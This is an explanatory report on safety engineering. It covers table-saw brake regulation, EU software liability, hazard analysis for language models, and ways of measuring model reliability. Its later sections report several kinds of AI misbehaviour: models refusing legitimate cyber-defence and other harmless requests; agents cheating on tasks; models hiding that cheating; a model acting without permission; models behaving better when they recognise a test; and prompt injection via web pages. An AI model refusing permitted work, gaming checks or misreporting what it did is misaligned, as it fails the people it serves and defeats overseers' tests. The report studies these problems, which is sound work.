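The inventors of the saw brake tried to make it compulsory. In April 2003, Stephen Gass and others associated with SawStop petitioned the CPSC for a mandatory standard. The agency opened a rulemaking in 2011, proposed a rule in 2017 and revised it in 2023. Under the proposal, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into a test probe that approached the blade at one meter per second.

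The CPSC estimated that blade contact sent 26,500 people to emergency rooms in 2017. It expected the rule to prevent or lessen 49,176 injuries a year. This number is larger because it includes people treated outside emergency rooms. The CPSC estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

Other manufacturers suspected that the rule would mainly benefit SawStop. In 2015 the company had asked the US International Trade Commission to block imports of Bosch's competing saw, and a ban followed in January 2017. By 2023 two of the patents on the technology had expired, and in 2024 SawStop offered to give up another important one if the rule took effect. Felder, which makes woodworking machines, had also developed a different system that senses a hand before it touches the blade and pulls the blade below the table with electromagnets. But Felder sold it only as an option on its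 most expensive sliding saw, so it did little to ease concerns about cheap saws.

The Power Tool Institute warned in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that prices would more than double, that small manufacturers might close and that others might stop making table saws. It also argued that the voluntary standard, which requires modular guards, was working, in which case the law required the CPSC to rely on it. The main evidence that the standard was not working is the CPSC's finding that injuries had not clearly declined. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, called the analysis of effects on small companies deficient in its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) and asked for a new one.

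The proposal ended when the CPSC's leadership changed its priorities. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"* reports that the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said the agency would no longer pursue rules that "impose unnecessary costs, restrict consumer choice, or reduce competition". The National Consumers League objected that blade injuries cost society more than $4 billion a year, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025, more than 22 years after the petition. No federal rule now requires a brake, and the agency would have to publish a new proposal to create such a rule.

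The withdrawal notice does not dispute the estimates of injuries or benefits. Even the lower benefit estimate leaves a wide margin for error, although it does not determine whether buyers should be free to choose a cheaper, more dangerous saw.

### Speed, expertise and gaps

The best argument for voluntary standards is that industry can act sooner, as it did with table saws. The voluntary requirement for modular guards took effect in January 2010, almost two years before the CPSC opened its rulemaking. Committees can also revise a standard without making the findings that a federal rule requires, and their members know how people build and use the machines. An agency that specified one mechanism might stop manufacturers from adopting a better one later.

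A fast standard has limited value if the measure it requires does not work, and the evidence on modular guards is weak. Voluntary standards are also not always fast, as the 40 years of sequential triggers show. Regulators can obtain expertise without leaving the decision to manufacturers. For the mower rule, the CPSC invited outside offers and accepted one from Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports* (CPSC, 1974). The work still took about nine years, and the result was challenged in court, according to a ruling published by Justia.

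Firearms fall outside most of this system. When Congress created the CPSC in 1972, it excluded firearms and ammunition from the definition of a consumer product, so the agency can regulate an air gun but cannot set a drop test for a pistol. Campaigners then asked the agency to ban handgun ammunition as a hazardous substance, and in 1976 Congress barred it from doing so. Supporters of the exemption feared that a safety agency could use its powers to ban guns. Critics reply that an agency could require a working firing-pin block without restricting who may own a pistol.

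In the United States, that leaves the industry's own tests, lawsuits such as those over the P320, and the laws of a few states. California, for example, requires a handgun model to pass a drop test before dealers can sell it. The EU's Machinery Regulation also excludes firearms and other weapons, as well as machines specially designed for the military or police.

Most of these rules cover the machine as the manufacturer supplies it, not what users do to it after the sale. Factory inspectors may find a missing guard, but nobody checks for one in a home garage. Under the EU's regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but a hobbyist who does so for personal use does not. The practical remedy is to give users less reason to tamper with the machine, as the CPSC tried to do with the mower's restart.

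### Software as a product

A person injured by a defective product in Europe can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It was unclear whether the original 1985 law covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces that law and defines software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that this includes cloud services and AI systems. The directive also covers firearms, because it applies to all movable goods.

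A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. For a product meant to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to do so, such as a saw brake that doesn't stop the blade when a finger touches it.

Suppose a robot mower cuts a child's foot a month after a software update. The family must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, which would be difficult without seeing the program. The directive helps in several ways:

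- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not, the court presumes that the mower was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the mower broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or causal link is likely.

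The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. It cannot escape liability by arguing that the mower was safe when sold, because it remains responsible for its updates and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

Another defense could matter more for complex software. A manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, including the period in which it still controlled the product. It is not enough that the manufacturer itself didn't know. Member states may restrict this defense, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

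The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work, and data used even partly for work. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner may have a claim for any resulting financial loss, but a company whose customer records are deleted has to rely on its contract or on other law. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

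Harmful text is a harder case because information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed wrong health advice. A language model is software, so a court could treat the same advice from a model either as information or as a product malfunction, and the directive does not clearly settle which.

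The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products first sold or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed "after 9 December" to "after 8 December", which removed a one-day gap. Older products stay under the previous law, so both laws will apply for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

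Member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many were late in preparing. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with drafts, and five with no visible progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. Unlike the government's draft, it lets courts order third parties, such as suppliers, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland still had no published draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government expected to meet the deadline. Victims generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company until national law contains it.

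Lawmakers are still debating whether AI needs further rules. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving separate liability rules for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). In Britain, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that strict product liability should cover software and AI, and expects to deliver its final report in late 2027.

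## Can hazards and a safe state be defined for open-ended output?

A hazard analysis has to anticipate harm, whereas a court can examine a language model's bad advice after it has hurt somebody. The analyst needs to know what the system is for, who will use it and where, and how it could hurt people. These are fairly easy to write down for a table saw, but much harder for a language model, which responds to almost any text.

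In HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry, analysts ask what would happen if a flow in a plant deviated from what was intended, for example if there were none, too much, or the wrong substance. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) say they would like to extend the method to general-purpose AI, but that it is unclear what would count as a deviation. If a nurse sets a syringe pump to 5 milliliters an hour, 10 is too much, but a program that answers any question has no such setting to compare its output with.

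### One model in three uses

Hazard analysis is easier once the model's use has been decided. Suppose three customers use the same model. An office worker drafts letters with it and reads each one before sending it. A health website lets the public ask it about medicines. A software company builds an agent on it that runs commands on a server without human approval.

| | Drafting letters | Medical advice | Running commands |
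|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a hazard | A false promise to a customer | A wrong dose | A command that deletes the wrong folder |
| Possible harm | A financial loss | Poisoning, or an untreated illness | Lost records, or a service that stops working |
| Who could catch the error | The worker, who knows the facts | Often nobody, since the user asked because they didn't know | Nobody, until the command has run |
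| Can anyone undo it? | Yes, until the letter goes out | Not once the patient has taken the medicine | Only if there is a backup |

The HAZOP questions now make sense again, because a dose can be too high and a command can act on the wrong folder.

*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) grades the uses of a language model in engineering in a similar way, combining four levels of autonomy, from assistance to full automation, with three levels of impact if the output is wrong. Under this scheme, the letters would carry minimal risk and the server agent high risk. Medical advice fits less well, because the scheme gives a fairly low autonomy level to a tool whose suggestions a person must approve. That is reasonable if the person is an engineer who can judge the suggestions, but a patient's approval gives no such protection against a wrong dose.

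The model is the same in all three uses. It may invent a date, a dose or a file name, and its customers can do little about this. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, points out that companies building on a general-purpose model have no say in its training and minimal control over its architecture.

The uses also overlap. The office worker can paste a question about a rash into the letter tool, which will probably answer it, so the tool's foreseeable misuse includes asking for medical advice. It doesn't include deleting folders, because the tool isn't connected to a server.

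### What hazard analyses have found

Several researchers have applied the established methods to generative systems anyway. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) used failure mode and effects analysis and STPA on software that generates images from text. They interviewed eight developers and evaluators, held workshops with 15 artists, and analyzed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with filters, and using the product to plan a film. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

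STPA revealed more than 50 possible failures and hazards without requiring knowledge of how the model worked inside. For example, a filter meant to remove foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words that particular social groups use, so the product would serve artists from those groups badly. STPA also revealed problems in how people work together. For instance, the team that sets the safety requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters.

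Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, examined a hypothetical agent that does research inside an AI company. The command to shut the agent down can be unsafe if staff give it late, give it without cause or leave it in force too long. Staff might delay because managers want the research finished and the security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a safety-analysis tool that relies on a language model. The hazards it identified include a report being emailed while the tool still shows unresolved errors.

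Most of these findings concern the people and software around the model. Rismani and colleagues left out the design of the image model because they could not easily divide it, unlike a relay circuit, into parts with separate functions. They also warn that the results depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary, and that predictions of failures that have not happened yet are hard to validate. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) avoids the last problem by starting from reports of real incidents, but this method can reveal only failures that have already happened.

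Some analysts do include the model's own failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) counts invented facts and unsound reasoning as failure modes, alongside timeouts and changes in connected software. But the analyst still has to work out what each kind of failure would mean in a particular product. McDermid and colleagues make this point about distributional shift, where conditions differ from those in the model's training data. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, the analyst has to ask whether the road signs differ in meaning or size, and whether a difference could put the car on an unsafe path.

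The methods also must start from a list of harms. Mylius assumed earlier work had supplied his list of hazards. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, compared three systems and found such a list much harder to make for some than for others. For a program that warns of sepsis in premature infants and one that controls insulin doses, the first loss listed was death or injury. For an image generator, the losses included creativity and diversity, and people disagree about what counts as losing those. "Use of the demo" was also too vague a boundary for the analysis, so the researchers narrowed it to making and publishing one particular output, such as a storyboard. They had to choose a use before they could tell which hazards anyone could control. Even then, an update or a new use can change what the system does faster than its safeguards change.

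### Does safety belong to the model?

Some engineers conclude that it makes no sense to call a model safe or unsafe. Jeffrey Snover argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that a model is a component, like a hard disk, and that only a system can be safe. A system that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" can do little harm, however capable its model is. The same model could kill people if it recommended diagnoses in an emergency room with no doctor to check them. Leveson and Turner had drawn a similar lesson from the Therac-25, whose software had harmed nobody in an older machine with protective circuits.

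McDermid and colleagues call assessing a system in its context "downstream" safety. One of their examples is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses when touching frail people. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, so the most important measure may be a way to disable the robot before they approach.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes tests with multiple-choice radiology questions. The conditions of use, such as whether the model received evidence with the question, accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than model family did. However, the tests covered only this kind of medical question, and one condition was unrealistically favorable because whoever wrote the evidence knew the correct answer.

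The opposing view is that some dangers are present in every use of a model. McDermid and colleagues call the approach based on this view "upstream" safety. They describe policies that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by late 2024 for testing whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, regardless of what products people later build on it.

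*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists in their own specialties. A letter-writing tool built on such a model can supply the same knowledge unless something blocks it. Anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can run it without any of the original safeguards.

McDermid and colleagues suggest treating such dangers as "particular risks", a term from aviation. When a jet engine bursts, its fragments can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, so engineers study that event's effects on the whole aircraft. But McDermid and colleagues hold that nobody can assess the benefit or risk of an ability without considering its application. For example, a model that can acquire computing resources by itself might use them for an attack, for cancer research or for pictures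 of cats.

The dispute is partly about definitions. The machinery definition counts even an enclosed blade as a hazard. Under that definition, a model's ability to help make a weapon is a hazard, and each product's filters and users determine the risk. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the whole system, so a model on its own cannot have a hazard. The machinery definition seems more useful for weapons, because filters can fail just as a blade's cover can come off. It is less useful for mistakes, because a mistake such as a wrong dose matters only where somebody might act on it. The analyst therefore has to look at how the model is used.

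Developers need to specify whether they are assessing a language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses a safety case for the claim that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own. The published case did not specify which of the two it meant by "model", so readers could not tell whether the argument still held after somebody connected a new tool.

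### Is refusal a safe state?

A saw is safe when its blade is at rest, and the nearest equivalent for a language model may be a refusal to answer. Refusing protects people when somebody asks how to make a pathogen more contagious, but it can do harm when the person asking has a good reason and needs the answer.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but language models refused 12.2 percent of them, with vague answers counted as refusals. They refused 43.8 percent of requests about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them. They also refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests.

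The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such a statement. When the researchers removed these statements and retried the same tasks, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. Attackers often claim permission too, which may be why the models treated the claim as suspicious.

Those models date from 2024. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) gives figures for six newer models, counting only refusals the model itself generated.

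| Harmless requests | Models | Share refused, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-defense competition | Three from 2024 | 6.6 to 19.5 percent |
| XSTest, an older set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones | Six newer models | 0.4 to 2.8 percent |
| FalseReject, a newer and harder set | The same six | 15.2 to 45.2 percent |

The newer models have almost stopped refusing the older test questions, but they still refuse many harmless requests that testers designed to look dangerous. Such requests are probably rarer in ordinary use, so the last row doesn't show how often a typical user is wrongly refused.

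Some wrongful refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. When another set of harmless requests was sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4 percent of them and the model itself refused a further 6.2 percent. The filter therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the wrongful refusals.

More refusals do not necessarily mean better protection. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions, with a protein from an ordinary human cell, from a dangerous microbe, or from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Overall refusal rates ranged from under 1 percent to about 95 percent. Some refusals may have been justified, but the model that best distinguished the riskier versions from the harmless ones had only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Weidener and colleagues also point out that a refusal at one step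 ends an automated research process.

Sometimes a chatbot should refuse one thing and continue with another. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. Refusing to describe a method protects them, but refusing to talk at all can cut off someone who is seeking help, and suicide prevention relies on keeping in contact. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that prompts based on psychological practice improved the quality of refusals by 28.1 percent over a generic prompt. This measures the responses, not whether users were safer afterwards.

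In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging each request instead of banning whole topics. The judgment would weigh how much an answer would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender, and consider how often legitimate users need such answers. This should reduce wrongful refusals, but refusal would still be far from a conventional safe state. A saw's brake always does the same thing, but a language model or its filter must first identify which danger it faces, and can get that wrong.

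### Silence, handover and halting

A system can also produce nothing. If a letter tool offers no draft, the worker writes the letter without it and nobody is hurt. But a missing output is dangerous when people take it as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the sepsis warning program stops receiving data and gives no alarm, a doctor may assume that the infant is well. Campbell and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agents that defend computer systems. If the model refuses one step, the agent may leave the system exposed and still report that it has finished.

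Handing over to a person works if someone suitable is available. A health website could pass every question about doses to a pharmacist, who would catch many wrong answers. But *RADE* (2026), a paper on running language models in practice, notes that a human checker may reduce severe failures but make the system too slow to use. A parent with a feverish child at night may not be able to wait. The person taking over also has to be paying attention, and the person in the Uber test car in Tempe was looking at a phone. In Mylius's analysis, the agent might even persuade the reviewer that its bad work is sound.

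Whether halting is a safe state for an agent depends on when the agent stops. If it is about to delete the wrong folder, halting protects the server. But an agent might instead be replacing the rules of a firewall, which controls what traffic can reach the server. If it halts after deleting the old rules and before writing the new ones, the server may be open to attack even though the stop control worked.

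Designers can avoid some of these half-finished states by having the agent prepare all the new rules first and then switch to them in a single step, as databases do when they group changes so that either all or none take effect. This doesn't help with irreversible actions, such as sending an email. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that an agent's errors can also accumulate from step to step, which means much of the harm may already have happened when it halts.

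In the approach of the car standard ISO 21448, a system detects that it has left the conditions it was designed for and switches to a safe fallback. For a car, those conditions might include dry roads and daylight, which sensors can check. Such a check is much harder to write for a program that accepts any question.

### Errors that look like good answers

A system can go to a safe state only if something triggers the change. In a fail-safe circuit, a broken wire stops the current, which opens a relay and puts the system in its safe state. A wrong answer from a language model provides no such trigger, because "take 50 milligrams" is as well-formed as "take 5 milligrams".

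Machines have hidden faults too, such as a welded contact in a stop button, but pressing the button reveals the fault. No single test can do this for a language model, because it may answer one question correctly and the next one wrongly. Snover observes that engineers know how to tell when a hard disk is about to fail, but not when a model is about to invent something.

This limits what a hazard analysis can achieve. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of a hazard in which a system produces faulty information, and derives the requirement that the system either not do so or warn the user when it does. The requirement is sensible, but meeting it takes a way to recognize faulty information, which is missing.

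A model can easily miss false information. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions together with false evidence, which often misled them. Refusing would have been useful here, but another model acting as judge found no refusals in a random sample of 1,600 answers. A manual check of 100 cases suggested that the judge's assessments were reasonable.

A model can express uncertainty in words or as a number. Software can also run the same question through the model several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. Repetition can catch errors that vary between attempts, but it misses a mistake that the model makes every time, just as a vote among several programs misses a mistake they all share. Neither method is much help if the error lies outside the model. *RADE* mentions out-of-date documents as one source of fluent but wrong answers, and there is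 no reason for a model to report uncertainty when it summarizes such a document accurately.

In the radiology study, dangerous overconfidence and high-risk errors both depended more on the conditions of use than on the model family. So a designer who finds that a model's stated confidence is a good warning in one product has to test it again in the next.

The person or system that receives a model's output can sometimes catch an error that the model does not flag. An office worker may remember what the company promised, and a server will reject a command that names a missing file. But a patient who asks about a dose often has nothing to compare the answer with.

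## How reliable can a generative system be shown to be?

A patient who cannot recognize a wrong dose needs to know how often the website gives one. Engineers would answer that kind of question with a failure rate for a valve and a long test for a simple program. Such a test takes little time on a language model, because a large service can answer millions of questions in minutes. Marking the answers is much harder, and so is showing that the results will hold for real users.

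### What accuracy leaves out

Most tests of agents run each task once and report the share of tasks completed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that this figure leaves out much of what a safety engineer would want to know. Suppose two agents each complete 80 percent of their tasks. One fails on the same fifth of the tasks every time, while the other fails at random. The first is easier to use safely, because people can learn which tasks not to give it.

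Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, and defined twelve measures for them.

| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently? | Inject faults with a probability of 20 percent, alter the formats, and try five rewordings |
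| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Ask the agent to rate its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how serious is the result? | Have a language model read the record of each run |

The measure of consistent results gives an agent a score of (2p-1)² on a task, where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, four give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the result is the same each time, so the score means little without the success rate.

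The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

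Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of new models, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The individual properties developed quite differently:

- Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another run. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of attempting a task.
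- Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the user reworded a request, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".
- Stated confidence has come closer to the true success rate. On GAIA, though, it has become no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some recent models it has become worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

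The third result matters most for building a fail-safe system. An agent that assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence cannot trigger a switch to a safe state, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Their test is also too small to rule one out. Even if none of its 130 runs (five for each of 26 tasks) had caused serious harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 2.3 percent on the rate of such harm. Repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent, so the true limit is higher.

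An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so one objection to this approach is that better models will solve the problem without special effort. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that no current model is close to it on realistic tasks. Their evidence is limited to two sets of tasks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each. They also turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these results suggest. The study does not include the strongest current models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and the trend may have changed since.

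### Cheating, and what 25 scenarios can show

Newer tests cover those models but measure a narrower kind of failure called reward hacking, or cheating, in which an agent passes the check on a task without doing the task. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* mentions an agent that might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 tests. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but pays for the public ones itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates of cheating across 25 scenarios.

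| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 percent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

If each of the 25 scenarios were run once, a single cheat would give a rate of 4 percent, so a rate of 0.8 percent must come from running the scenarios several times. Repetition gives a precise rate for these 25 scenarios, but it provides much less evidence about other situations, for which the sample is still only 25.

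Suppose one kind of temptation always makes a model cheat, and 5 percent of the temptations the model meets at work are of that kind. The chance that 25 random scenarios include none of that kind is 0.95²⁵, or 28 percent. By the rule of three, a model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios might still cheat in up to about 12 percent of situations. Both figures assume a random sample, but testers choose scenarios that offer an opportunity to cheat. The rates therefore apply to opportunities, and an agent that rarely gets one will cheat on a smaller share of its tasks.

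The test is good evidence for large differences between models, but weaker evidence for small ones. If each scenario counts equally, a model that cheats in 62.8 percent of runs must cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios, and no plausible change in the selection would bring its rate down to GPT-6.2 Astra's. One scenario in which a model always cheats adds 4 points to its rate, so the choice of a single scenario could account for the whole difference between 0.8 and 4.1 percent.

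Other tests give different rates for the same model. CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, puts Claude Opus 5.5 at 11 percent, according to IT Brew. That is still the best result on that test, and Grok and Gemini again do badly, at 78 and 75 percent. The ranking therefore seems more trustworthy than any single percentage.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran more trials on somewhat older models. It gave each one 475 runs at finding a hidden "flag" in a computer system within set limits, and counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs, the margin of error is about three points, so the differences between the three OpenAI models are too small to rank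 them. Most of the models also did not admit afterwards that they had cheated. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that cheating can also spoil the test, because a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited a flaw in the task.

### One answer in a million

Even a low rate of cheating matters when a system acts often. An agent that cheats at 0.8 percent of opportunities would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 independent opportunities. Gray Swan's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, therefore sets a target of "very close to 0%".

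Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day, and one in a million is harmful. It would give 1,000 harmful answers a day, or 365,000 a year, but someone who asks it ten questions a day would get one about every 270 years. The choice between these figures resembles the woodworkers' dispute with the CPSC over whether to count injuries per cut or per saw. A user deciding whether to ask a question can reasonably look at the risk per answer, while a regulator or a hospital has to deal with the total.

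The 1,000 answers would probably be spread unevenly across subjects. A language model's mistakes are at least partly systematic, so one learned error about a common medicine could produce hundreds of these answers. The developer could correct such an error for all users at once, but only after somebody had noticed it.

To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in a million, testers need three million answers, all of them harmless. The chatbot produces that many in a little over four minutes. If a person needs a minute to check each answer, checking them all takes 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. To show that the chatbot gives less than one harmful answer a day, testers would need three billion harmless answers and 25,000 years of checking.

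Developers therefore use other language models as judges. If a judge misses half of the harmful answers at random, testers can compensate by doubling the number of answers it checks. But if it misses every harmful answer of a certain kind, checking more answers won't reveal them.

### When the conditions do not hold

The rule of three also assumes realistic, independent trials and a constant probability of failure. These assumptions are reasonable for a valve in a steady process, but any of them can fail for a chatbot open to the public.

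Drawing test questions at random from last month's real ones is better than inventing them, but the sample becomes outdated when a new group of users arrives or the news changes what people ask about. Rabanser and colleagues' results suggest that even rewording the same requests can change the failure rate.

A random sample measures how often people come across a failure by chance, but attackers search for failures and can keep trying. Gray Swan (2025) reported that participants in a month-long contest in 2025 made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave, and 62,000 (3.4 percent) succeeded. Once somebody finds an attack that works, others can copy it, so a failure that would turn up once in a billion random questions can become common.

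The Frontier Hazard Tracker allows for this by counting how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Its test hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. The best result was 2.3 percent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the worst was 94.3 percent, for an open model from Nvidia. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the best result would imply about 0.16 percent per attempt, and an attacker would have a nearly 80 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The true figure could be much lower if the successes came from a few weak scenarios, or higher because attackers learn from their failures.

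**Developers update the models.** A new version may be worse in ways nobody intended. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report on GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often went ahead without asking permission, and OpenAI cancelled its launch. The tests revealed these problems before release, but the developer has to repeat the tests, including the marking, after every update.

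**A model may recognize a test.** If a model behaves better when a question looks like a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a longer test will not correct it. Suppose a model fails on one real request in 1,000, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and makes no mistakes on those. The testers will measure one failure in 10,000. Volkswagen similarly programmed some diesel engines to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, which researchers uncovered by measuring the exhaust on the road. OpenAI's training guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognize tests and to set thresholds that would block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Replaying real requests should help because they contain fewer clues that they are a test, but this is harder for an agent whose test also needs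 realistic files, tools and people.

Despite these problems, a test can still show that a system is bad, and a developer can learn much from comparing two versions on the same questions. But when the conditions do not hold, testing cannot provide an upper limit on how often the system will do harm in use.

### Models that check one another

If one model gives a wrong dose in one answer out of 1,000, a developer might have two more models check each answer. If the three models failed independently, they would rarely all accept the same mistake. But language models learn from much of the same text, by similar methods, and several studies have measured how much this makes them fail together.

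*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong. In results for 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so random guessing would produce a match a third of the time. The models matched 60 percent of the time on average. In a larger set of 349 models, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing. Pairs from the same company matched more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

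*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure, and examined how it affects judging. The study used nine models to mark the answers of 39 others as right or wrong. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the study adjusted for those models' accuracy. In one example, a judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model's answers as right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model's 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test. This is probably because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will accept the wrong answer.

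Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, expressed the effect as a number of independent judges. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n-1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of question each, had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 judges. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. All three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

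The table gives the results of a vote among those three. In each case, the judges had to choose the better of two answers. The last column is calculated from the judges' average accuracy.

| Test | One judge, on average | Majority of three | Majority, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General set, 400 pairs | 92 percent right | 93 percent | 98 percent |
| Safety set, 300 pairs | 71 percent right | 68 percent | 80 percent |

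Voting removed about a sixth of the errors on the general set, whereas voting among independent judges would have removed more than three-quarters. Voting did not help on the safety set.

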